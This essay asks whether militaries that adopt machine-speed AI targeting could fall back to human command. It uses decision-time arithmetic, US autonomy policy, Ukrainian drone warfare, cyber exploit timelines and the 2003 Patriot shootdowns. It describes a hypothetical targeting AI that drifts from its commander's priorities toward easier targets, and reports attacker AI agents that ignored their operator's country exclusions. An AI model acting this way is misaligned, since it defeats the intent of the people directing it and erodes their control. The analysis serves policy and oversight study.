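# Machine-speed warfare and whether a military can fall back on human command

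## The claim that militaries cannot go back to human command

Machine-speed warfare is fighting in which computers set the pace and act too fast for a person to decide each step. Militaries already fight this way in a few narrow tasks, chiefly shooting down incoming missiles, and they are increasingly using AI software to help find targets and assign weapons to them. Several strategists have concluded from this trend that a state cannot give up such systems after adopting them. They argue that once a rival's AI systems fight at machine speed, a military that returned to human-paced command, in which a person must decide each step before it goes ahead, would be accepting defeat.

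Suppose a commander at war uses an AI system that finds enemy artillery in drone video and radar data and matches each gun to a drone that can reach it. She told the system to put rocket launchers first, but over a week her staff notice that it keeps sending drones at old towed guns, apparently because those are easier to hit, though nobody can confirm that from the logs. She wants to switch it off. Her operations officer points out that the staff need about forty minutes to match a target to a drone by hand, that enemy launchers move ten minutes after firing, and that the enemy will keep using its own system whatever she does. If she switched the system off, her staff could follow her priorities again, but they would miss most of their targets.

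The case is invented, but its software resembles what armies already use. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It manages them through Delta, a battlefield program that combines feeds from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the force would be unmanageable without such a shared system.

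The commander is suffering what writers on delegation call agency loss, the harm done when an agent's actions depart from what those who gave it the task want. Her exit option is whatever she could still do after she stopped using the agent. Many proposals for keeping AI under control assume that people can, as a last resort, stop using a system that misbehaves. If the strategists are right, a military at war has no workable exit option.

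### The kill chain and the person in it

Officers use the term "kill chain" for the five steps of a strike: finding the target, identifying it, deciding whether to attack, firing, and checking the result. The commander's software finds and identifies targets and chooses which drone should fire, leaving her staff to decide whether to attack and perhaps to check the result.

The kill chain describes one strike. Military writers describe the contest as a whole using the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, which the US Air Force officer John Boyd devised. Each side watches the situation, makes sense of it, chooses and acts, and its action changes what the other side sees next. The side that completes the cycle faster acts on more recent information, while its slower opponent responds to a situation that has already passed, as the commander's staff would if they sent a drone to a spot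 that a launcher had left half an hour earlier.

A hypothetical example shows why the human step comes under pressure even when nobody sets out to remove it. Suppose finding a target takes twenty minutes, identifying it ten, deciding whether to fire five, firing five, and checking the result ten. The chain takes fifty minutes, and the person's decision accounts for a tenth of it. If software cuts each of the other four steps to one minute, the chain takes nine minutes, and the same five-minute decision accounts for more than half. The person decides as quickly as before but is now the largest delay, and so the obvious place to look for ways to save more time.

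Three terms describe a person's control over an automated system. Someone in the loop must approve each action. Someone on the loop watches the system and can stop it, but it carries on unless they do. Someone out of the loop cannot intervene in time. The US military uses "out-of-the-loop" for weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts (2021). The journal adds that real weapons do not fit neatly into these categories. Operators commonly launch Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles over an area before it strikes, with preprogrammed objectives, but it can loiter for up to two and a half hours.

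Whether a supervisor is on the loop depends as much on the time available as on the system's design. A supervisor who can stop a one-minute engagement with a button is out of the loop when the engagement takes half a second, because there is no time to press it. A military can therefore move people out of the loop without changing any rule, by speeding up the rest of the chain.

### Four meanings of "fallback"

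Arguments over whether a military could fall back from AI tend to run together four different things.

The most demanding kind is the human-only fallback, the ability to keep fighting with people making every decision after the AI systems are off. Radios, cameras and digital maps may stay, because they only carry information. Fighting this way takes many people. CSIS counts three to six for a single strike by one first-person-view drone, a small craft that a pilot steers through its camera. The crew can include a pilot, a sensor operator, a payload engineer and a commander who decides whether to strike. At that rate, a hundred simultaneous strikes would occupy 300 to 600 people.

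A milder option is to keep the AI running but require a person to approve each action it proposes. This only partly solves the problem when the software selects the wrong targets. The commander could reject the towed guns one by one, but she could not approve a strike on a rocket launcher that the system never listed.

A military might also return to older automation, meaning software that follows fixed rules its engineers wrote and can read. Such systems are fast, and countries have had them for air and missile defence, on land and at sea, since at least the 1980s. Their record is mixed and includes the 2003 friendly-fire incidents involving the US Patriot missile system. They also do only narrow jobs, and no rule-based program from that era could identify artillery in drone video.

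The remaining option is to replace one supplier's AI with another's, which the United States has already attempted. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Changing suppliers sacrifices no speed once the new system is running, but it fixes agency loss only if the new system does not have the same fault as the old one.

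### Hyperwar, the battlefield singularity and Work's question

The idea's best-known English name, "hyperwar", comes from "On Hyperwar", a July 2017 article by the retired US Marine general John Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain. In a later piece for the U.S. Naval Institute, they describe hyperwar as conflict that will unfold "at speeds we cannot fully anticipate". It includes autonomous weapons, but they attribute most of its speed to AI that analyses intelligence in near real time and AI that supports commanders' decisions, which they say speeds up detecting, deciding and acting even where people still control the weapons. They consider the benefits of a faster OODA loop too large for any military to ignore.

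Both men had a stake in that conclusion, since Husain founded and ran SparkCognition, an AI company, and Allen sat on its board. They expect a country's population to matter less as machines take over soldiers' work, and they picture barely manned fleets and small, rich states projecting power far from home. They do not mention that a state with such forces would have few people to fall back on, even if it were willing to switch the machines off.

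Chinese scholars have described something similar. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, credits them with the phrase "battlefield singularity". He uses it for a tipping point at which war moves too fast for humans to control and machines conduct the large-scale fighting. Scharre also quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense who pushed the American military towards AI, asking how the United States would respond if rivals turned to "Terminators" whose "decisions are bad, but they're faster".

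Scharre restated the case in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He compares war to the stock market, where trading programs act in milliseconds and firms that dislike the pace must match it anyway. The programs have sometimes set off flash crashes, sudden collapses in price that no person had time to stop. Scharre fears a "flash war" that escalates in the same way. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too violently, but he sees no equivalent in war, and he does not know how anyone would enforce a speed limit on warfare.

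Scharre holds that militaries can choose how they use the technology. He argues that people still add value because machines make mistakes and enemies do unexpected things, and that human control over escalation is essential. He also thought the shift might take several decades. Some months later, CSIS found that no country had yet fielded a drone that could carry out a whole mission by itself from a stated goal, though it judged that Russia had come closest with its V2U drone.

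### The argument in five premises

Neither Allen and Husain nor Scharre sets the whole case out as a chain of steps. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Some fighting leaves less time than a person needs to decide.
2. In such fighting, the faster side wins.
3. A human approval step placed inside a fast system does not preserve control.
4. So, once rivals have such systems, going back to human command means accepting defeat.
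5. So a state will keep its AI systems even when they drift from its commanders' intent.

Much depends on the word "some" in the opening premise. Few people dispute that a warship under missile attack has seconds to respond. But a war also includes weeks of supply, manoeuvre and planning, and a navy could leave missile defence to machines while people ran everything else at their own pace. (4) follows from (1) only if the fast fighting decides the war by itself or spreads to most of it. Scharre expects it to spread, with machine control growing over the decades from the narrow domain of today's missile defence to an entire front.

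It is close to a truism that a faster force beats an equally good slower one. Work's question requires a stronger premise about speed, because the rival he imagines decides faster but worse. His argument applies to a commander whose software is misdirecting her drones only if speed outweighs a loss of quality about as large as the one she is suffering, and fast moves in the wrong direction have shaped much of military history.

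Premise (3) is meant to rule out a compromise in which a state keeps its fast systems but has a person approve each decision. If that worked, the state would never face the choice in (4). The argument for the premise is that a person who takes time to examine each proposal removes the speed that justified the system, while a person who keeps up by approving proposals without examining them no longer controls anything. If there is an exception, it is in fighting that is slow enough for a real check yet too complex for people to handle unaided.

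The step to (5) makes the argument a concern for AI safety, but Allen and Husain do not take it in their article. Premise (4) alone does not establish (5). A state deciding whether to keep a drifting system compares the harm from the drift with the harm of fighting on without the system. Premise (4) makes the second harm very large, but severe drift could still be worse, for example if the system had begun to fire on its own side's troops. So (5) holds for mild or hidden drift and weakens as drift becomes severe and obvious.

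The argument counts against only two of the four kinds of fallback. Premises (1) and (2) count against fighting with people alone, and (3) counts against having people approve what machines propose. None of the three counts against using older automation, which is also fast, or a second supplier's AI. So even if every premise were true, the commander might still be able to drop the particular system that is failing her. She could not drop all such systems at once, which matters if they share the fault.

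### What US policy requires

American policy leaves more room for machine speed than officers' talk of keeping humans "in the loop" suggests. Scharre points out that the phrase is not official US policy. The governing document is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, dates from January 2023 and was the first major update, according to Scharre (2023) in *NOTEWORTHY*. Its central clause calls for systems designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer who switches on an automatic defence after judging the conditions suitable may satisfy that clause without approving any individual shot.

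Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level is or who determines it. The directive also does not ban any type of weapon. Lawfare explains that it sets out when a highly autonomous system must go through an extra review. Breaking Defense reports that the deputy secretary can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need", which would presumably include a war against a faster enemy. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through the review.

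The directive does not cover cyber operations, where machine speed is most familiar. As usually read, it might not cover the commander's targeting software either. CSIS notes that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by function, as a system that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It says readers still apply the definition to the drone or missile and overlook the software that picks the targets and directs the drones. CSIS wants the definition to cover that software.

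Policy is also the only thing that keeps some existing weapons semi-autonomous, meaning that a person still chooses the targets. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, their makers have already built them to be able to operate without that person. Moving them to machine speed would require a change of orders but no new engineering.

On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the directive, with a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether the deadline allowed enough analysis, and asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly fire. He credited the existing directive with ensuring that systems allow for termination. However, a commander's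 ability to shut down a system does not ensure that her forces can keep fighting without it.

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmation that the Pentagon has issued the update, and the 2023 text remains the latest confirmed version. Congress may set the policy's wording in law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require the department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft does not specify what that judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

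Funding and organisation for autonomous warfare have moved faster than the rules. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office, began in late 2025 with $225 million. CSIS reports that the request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and an internal memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial operating capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

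The June memorandum addresses the danger of losing an AI system, but only through the actions of a supplier or an enemy. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, and to bring in models from several vendors. It requires that systems be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". The published text contains no instruction to maintain or practise a way of fighting without AI, though the memorandum called for a classified annex.

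## When there is no time for a human to decide

A person can drop out of a military decision for three reasons. There may be less time than one decision takes. There may be time for one decision, but too many arriving together. Or the person may have enough time but be unable to reach the weapon because the enemy has jammed the radio link. Premise (1), that some fighting leaves less time than a person needs to decide, strictly covers only the first reason, although writers on machine speed cite all three. Extra staff can handle many decisions at once, and a cable can replace a jammed radio link, but neither helps when a missile will arrive before a person can decide.

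The decision window runs from the moment someone knows enough to decide to the last moment the decision can still have an effect. It is always shorter than the attack itself. If a missile flies for three minutes, the defenders have less than three minutes to decide, because they must first detect it and then leave their interceptor enough time to reach it.

### Missiles, rockets and mortars

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student project at MIT, breaks the defence against Iraqi missiles in 2003 into timed steps. It puts the flight time of an Al Hussein missile at six to seven minutes and that of an Al Samoud at three to four. An American Patriot battery took about 20 seconds to detect a launch, with help from other sensors. Its officer and an assistant then needed 10 to 60 seconds to verify the launch, work out where the missile would land and identify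 it. Choosing a launcher and loading data into the interceptor took another 20 seconds. The whole sequence lasted 50 to 100 seconds, between a fifth and a little over half of an Al Samoud's flight.

Bertuccelli gives no flight time for the interceptor. If it needed 30 seconds, a missile with a three-minute flight would leave the crew 110 seconds to decide (180 less 20 for detection, 20 for the launcher and 30 for the interceptor). The human step took at most 60 seconds, so a trained crew would have time to decide about a single missile, even though Patriot also has a mode that fires without waiting for them. The margin depends on early warning, however. A battery that first detected the same missile halfway through its flight would have about 40 seconds, less than the slowest identifications took.

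Anti-ship missiles that skim the sea leave even less time to decide, because the curve of the earth hides them until they are close. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can first see a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. Suppose the radar needs 10 seconds to establish a track, and the ship wants to hit the missile 5 kilometres out with an interceptor that takes 6 seconds to get there. If the missile flies at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, the crew has about 60 seconds to decide. At 900 metres per second, it has about 10 seconds. The speeds and reaction times are illustrative round numbers.

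In ten seconds, an operator can press a button but cannot look up where a track came from, ask another ship what its radar shows, or do any of the checking that took Patriot crews up to a minute. Whether premise (1) holds for the fast missile therefore depends on what counts as deciding. People can keep up with nearly everything if a reflex counts, but ten seconds is too short if deciding means finding out something that could change the answer.

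Mortars and short-range rockets leave similarly little time. A mortar bomb fired from 4 kilometres away spends roughly half a minute in the air. If a radar needs 8 seconds to work out where it will land, and a defensive gun must open fire 8 seconds before impact, about 13 seconds remain for a decision. A rocket on a similar arc from 8 kilometres allows about 12 seconds more. But these threats are easier to identify, since no friendly aircraft flies like a mortar bomb. The hard decision is whether a gun may fire at anything on such a path over a particular base, and a commander can make it the day before.

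*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) bases a general proposal on this kind of advance decision. It starts from mission command, in which a leader states the purpose of an operation and the risks she will accept, then trusts subordinates to work out the details. People would command machines in the same way, setting intent and limits beforehand, when they have more time to decide, instead of controlling each action. The weakness is that the commander has to foresee the situations in which her limits will apply, which is much easier for a gun guarding a base against mortar bombs than for a drone hunting vehicles among farms.

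### Sixty missiles and four consoles

An attacker can also overwhelm a crew that would have had time to decide on each missile if it came alone. Suppose sixty missiles appear on a battery's screens at even intervals over three minutes. The battery has four consoles, and each operator needs 20 seconds per decision. An operator can make nine decisions in three minutes, so the crew makes 36, and 24 missiles still await a decision when the last one appears.

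The queue grows because a missile appears every 3 seconds while the crew finishes a decision only every 5. At first this does no harm, since each missile waits only a little longer than the one before. If each missile has a decision window of 100 seconds, the crew reaches every one that appears in the first two minutes. After that the wait is too long, and the crew fails to reach two of every five new missiles in time.

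Doubling the consoles to eight lets the crew make 72 decisions in three minutes, which eliminates the queue. Seven would be just enough. More operators can therefore solve a staffing shortage, provided that someone divides up the tracks so that no two operators work on the same one. Adding operators does not help against the supersonic sea-skimmers, because each missile leaves 10 seconds for a decision that takes 20. Even sixty operators, one per missile, would all finish too late.

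Russia's drone raids on Ukraine are a real case of defenders facing too many targets. CSIS (2025) counted about 200 launches a week of the Shahed, a cheap one-way attack drone, in September 2024, and more than 1,000 a week by March 2025. It judged that the stress on air defences mattered more than whether any single drone hit. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at about 180 kilometres an hour, so one detected 30 kilometres away arrives in ten minutes. Russia has since added jet-powered drones, which at three times the speed would cover that distance in a little over three minutes. Either is enough time for a person to decide about one drone.

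Ukraine responded to mass attacks largely with more people and cheaper weapons. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, describes a shift from scarce missiles to mobile gun teams, passive sensors and low-cost interceptor drones, in a layered system that could absorb such attacks. The study gives manpower as much weight as technical performance. The defence still relies on software to fuse the sensor data and cue the gunners, but the extra people did part of what the extra consoles do in the example.

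Extra staff help less when the work cannot be split up. The commander in the opening example needs forty minutes to match a target to a drone by hand, but an enemy launcher moves after ten. More officers could shorten the matching if it consisted of separate checks, but not if each step depended on the one before. In that case, she could decide in time only if software did the matching and left her to accept or reject the result.

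### Hackers and patches

The most quoted evidence that people are too slow comes from cyber conflict. Defenders usually fix a software flaw by installing a patch, so the time they have runs from the flaw's disclosure to the first attack that uses it. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, argues that this time has shrunk so much that having a person review an AI-written patch is, in some settings, "the step that ensures we lose".

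The interval between disclosure and attack has shrunk. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measured an average of 63 days in 2018–19 and five in 2023, according to *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an analysis published by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. By 2024 the average attack came a day before disclosure. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's annual review, put the 2025 average at seven days before disclosure.

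The Cipher Brief's contributor relies on a steeper series, the Zero Day Clock, which a group of security researchers maintains. StackHawk, a security vendor, gives its averages as 2.3 years for 2018, 21.5 days for 2025 and minus 23 hours for 2026, and the Clock's own projection reaches one minute by 2028. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, disputes the curve. Few people recorded exploitation systematically in 2018, so data for the early years are sparse. The project has also defined its measure both as the time to a confirmed attack and as the time to a working exploit, which may exist long before anyone uses it. The Clock takes its disclosure dates from the US National Vulnerability Database, and a flaw can become public well before it gets an entry there. Jericho works on a competing database, which lists 89 flaws exploited before disclosure in 2024, while the Clock lists 320. Jericho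 still expects that AI could greatly reduce the time needed to write exploits.

By other measures, the time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation is still above zero. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) reports a finding by the security company Rapid7 that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. This probably overstates the time defenders have, since a flaw can reach the list some time after the first attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* cites VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws. VulnCheck found that attackers hit almost 30% of the flaws newly exploited in 2025 on or before the day of formal publication, up from 24%. For the other 70% or so, the first known attack came later.

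The average can be negative even if most flaws leave defenders some time. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after disclosure and a tenth 115 days before it, the average is minus seven days, although defenders had five days to respond to nine of the ten. Reviewing patches faster would not have helped with the tenth, because there was no patch to install. The Mandiant figure is good evidence that patching alone cannot protect anyone, but it does little to show that human review makes defenders too slow.

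Where a patch exists, most of the delay in installing it comes from something other than human review. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, and 107 days for others, based on the credit-rating company's analysis of data from February 2026. Moody's does not separate the time people spend reviewing a patch from the time they spend testing, scheduling and installing it, but if review took a whole day, removing it would cut 87 days to 86.

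The contributor's argument is stronger for defenders who are already quick. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains a web library for the programming language OCaml, published a security fix so that others could review it. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* that somebody began probing Madhavapeddy's web server for that flaw about ten minutes later. His own AI agent, with only a rough hint about where to look, had built a working exploit in under a minute. The fix was then public for two weeks before its formal release. That is plainly too long now, and secrecy offers limited protection, since Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, concludes from the same incident that a rumour of a flaw is enough for an agent to find it. An hour of private review followed by immediate release would still be slower than the probes, but it would lose far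 less time than the two-week review and keep a human check on the code.

An attack already under way can be much faster. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes an attacker who used AI agents on 31 August 2026 to build exploits for PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, and later broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. No official could have seen the first break-in and warned the eleventh victim in time. But Ezra and Zhang note that the two flaws the agents exploited had been public for four days when the attacker began, so if a fix was available by then, a customer could have spent a day reviewing it and still been safe. They add that the agents ignored the attacker's list of 28 countries to avoid, so the attacker suffered agency loss too.

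Kutscher reports that the median time between one criminal group's break-in to a network and its hand-off to a second group, which often deploys ransomware, fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second's tools during the break-in. Nobody can investigate an alert in 22 seconds, so any defence against the hand-off has to be automatic, such as software that disconnects the infected computer. A person can reconnect it later if the alarm was false. Yet intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and 122 days in espionage cases, so in those intrusions the defenders had time to decide on a response but did not know they needed one.

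### Jamming in Ukraine

Small attack drones became less dependent on their pilots in Ukraine because jamming kept cutting the radio link between them. The pilot of a first-person-view drone normally steers it over this link. Jamming is strongest near the target, where the drone also flies low and the signal is weakest, so the link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres. By then the pilot has already chosen the target and still has time to steer, but the commands do not reach the drone.

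Ukrainian engineers responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot locks the drone onto a target and software flies the last stretch. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews, reports that drones that steer themselves hit 70 to 80% of the time, against 10 to 20% under manual control, and that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. In combat, the lock works from about a kilometre away on average, and from two at best. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last kilometre takes 36 seconds. The pilot chooses the target, but if the link then fails, nobody can call off the strike during those 36 seconds, even if a civilian car pulls alongside.

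Such drones were rare when CSIS counted them. Ukraine bought about 10,000 in 2024, out of nearly 2 million drones built. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a CSIS analyst's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, which would have meant about a million. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, Stepanenko (2025) judged that the AI revolution had yet to arrive. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that trees and glinting puddles confuse the targeting software, so operators double-check the targets it locks onto.

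Ukraine has also kept pilots in control by flying some drones on a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands without a radio signal to jam. By September 2026 these made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine’s National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, but under heavy jamming it could either use cables or let a machine decide, and it put most of its drones on cables. Its choice counts against the idea that jamming forces an army to hand the decision to a machine.

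Cables suit the front line better than long-range strikes. Since late 2025 Ukraine has fielded large numbers of drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres that home in on targets semi-autonomously, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Distance also lengthens the time out of contact. If a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour loses its link 50 kilometres from its target, it has twenty minutes left to fly, and a truck the pilot saw earlier may have driven away by the time it arrives. Software that can only follow a locked target is then useless, and the drone has to find a target itself.

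Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026, and some of its designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. McAuliffe (2026), a specialist in weapons technology, wrote in September in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but she considers it plausible that hundreds or thousands could operate at once within a few years. She worries that the incentives to field them will push aside human judgement about proportionate force and civilians.

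None of this shows that people are too slow to decide. Cut communications links can still prevent them from deciding, and this happens even in fighting slow enough for them to keep up. Premise (1) therefore understates how often people are unable to decide and overstates how often nothing can be done about it.

### Where there is plenty of time

Most decisions in a war allow far more time than these limits. American air planners traditionally prepare each day's strikes over a cycle of about three days, and a campaign takes weeks or months to plan. A commander who spends two hours questioning a day's strike plan uses less than 3% of that three-day cycle. The Cipher Brief's contributor, who wants machine speed in parts of cyber defence, accepts that people add value in planning, intelligence analysis and logistics. Pressure to hurry a campaign plan comes from what the enemy may do in the meantime,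 so the case for hurrying depends on premise (2), that the faster side wins.

The table sorts the cases by the reason a person drops out. An asterisk marks times that come from the illustrative arithmetic above.

| Decision | Time left for a person | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| One ballistic missile with a flight of 3 to 7 minutes | About 2 to 6 minutes* with early warning | Nothing, if warning comes early |
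| Sixty such missiles within 3 minutes | Under 2 minutes each* | Numbers; seven or eight consoles would cope |
| One subsonic sea-skimming missile | About 60 seconds* | Nothing for one missile; numbers in a salvo |
| One supersonic sea-skimming missile | About 10 seconds* | Time, for any real check |
| Mortar bomb or short-range rocket | About 13 to 25 seconds* | Time, though a commander can set the rule in advance |
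| Mass raid by slow attack drones | Up to 10 minutes each* | Numbers, unless there are enough crews |
| Hand-off between criminal groups inside a network | 22 seconds | Time |
| Approving a patch for a known flaw | Often days, sometimes none | Usually nothing; installation is the longer delay |
| Last stretch of a drone strike under jamming | Enough, if the link holds | The link; a cable restores it at short range |
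| Matching a drone to a launcher that moves after 10 minutes | 10 minutes, against 40 by hand | Time, unless software does the matching |
| Planning a day's air strikes or a campaign | Days to months | Nothing |

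## Automated air and missile defence as a precedent

Armies and navies have let machines fire at incoming missiles for decades, and their record can be used to test premise (4), that a military cannot return to human command without accepting defeat. The best-documented case is Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks, and American commanders then took away the batteries' authority to fire while the war was still going on.

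Much of what the public knows about Patriot's automation comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on the system in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recounts that he warned the Army in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode, without success. The events of 2003 vindicated him, so he has a reason to describe them in a way that supports his warning. But a British board of inquiry and a Pentagon advisory panel examined the same events and also concluded that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

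### The mode that came from Safeguard

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, the first American ballistic missile defence system to enter service. Safeguard guarded missile silos in North Dakota for a few months in the mid-1970s with nuclear-armed interceptors. Once its crew had permission to begin, computers ran the battle almost unaided. Hawley considers that reasonable for a weapon meant to fight the opening of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there for a computer to mistake for a warhead, and a country under nuclear attack would tolerate errors it would not accept in any other war.

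Patriot operates in the lower airspace, where friendly jets mix with enemy aircraft and missiles. Its software handles ambiguous cases poorly, which engineers call brittleness. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode did not suit defence against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told units not to use that mode. The designers had included it partly because Safeguard's logic was available and partly because a mostly automatic defence might help in some Cold War battles.

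For about its first seven years, Patriot could fire by itself and only policy kept it from doing so, as with the semi-autonomous weapons that Tan describes today. When Iraq began firing Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in January 1991, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley judges that hitting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to control step by step. But the timings in Bertuccelli's study suggest that a trained crew often has time to approve or reject firing at a single missile.

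The results seemed to justify the change, as the Army at first claimed that Patriots had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds they engaged. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the MIT physicist Theodore Postol then examined video of 28 of those attempts and found no destroyed warheads. A congressional study concluded that the best evidence supported between zero and four intercepts, and the Army eventually lowered its own figure to 24. There were also stories of near misses on friendly aircraft, which Hawley calls anecdotal. The Army still came out of the war confident in the automatic mode and went on to reduce its crews' training and experience. The mode had been brought into use in an emergency, and a reputation that the evidence did not support helped keep it in use for the next twelve years.

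### What the crew does in each mode

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control van, where two soldiers watch the same picture of the sky. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries. The table shows the sequence Hawley describes for one object.

| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and classify | The radar finds the object, and software classifies it as an aircraft or a type of missile | The same |
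| Judge whether it is hostile | Operators add what they know from other units and apply the rules of engagement | Operators can do the same, but the software does not wait for them |
| Decide | An operator must authorise the shot, or nothing fires | The software fires unless an operator stops it |
| Intercept | The interceptor steers to the target, and an operator can abort it in flight | The same |

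If the operators are too confused to act, a battery in semi-automatic mode holds its fire and the object may hit something, whereas a battery in automatic mode shoots. Suppose a crew needs 40 seconds to establish that a track is a friendly jet, while the software is ready to fire after 20 seconds and the interceptor flies for 15. In semi-automatic mode the crew never authorises the shot, but in automatic mode the interceptor reaches the jet five seconds before they finish checking.

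Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence the software, short of stopping it. A unit could restrict the mode to ballistic missiles, but the software classifies the targets, so this limit cannot protect an aircraft that has been misclassified as a ballistic missile.

### Two friendly aircraft

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, Patriot's assigned job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, with no general role against aircraft. Batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. US units made 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi missiles, and the board counted eight of these as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

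The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's screens showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, though it needed to cover only Iraq's. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly when the battery challenged it by radio, had probably lost power without the crew knowing. The battery had not loaded one of the sets of identification codes that coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider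 air picture.

The soldiers fired the missile themselves. According to the Ministry of Defence, they had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and engage early. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at under ten seconds. The Tornado supports premise (1) only if the shorter time is right. The British figure deserves more weight, because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder and was timing this engagement, while Hawley mentions his number in passing in a discussion of ballistic missiles. US Central Command found that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

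Two days later a Patriot battery locked its radar on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that disabled the battery without hurting anyone.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look", so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could still track and select targets in automatic mode, but a launcher could not fire until someone returned it to ready. This put a person back into the decision without changing the software.

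On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired a PAC-3 interceptor. The PAC-3 uses its own seeker to find its target at the end of the flight and destroys it by collision. With no missile to find, the seeker picked up the F/A-18, which was flying nearby. UPI (2003) reported that White had named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

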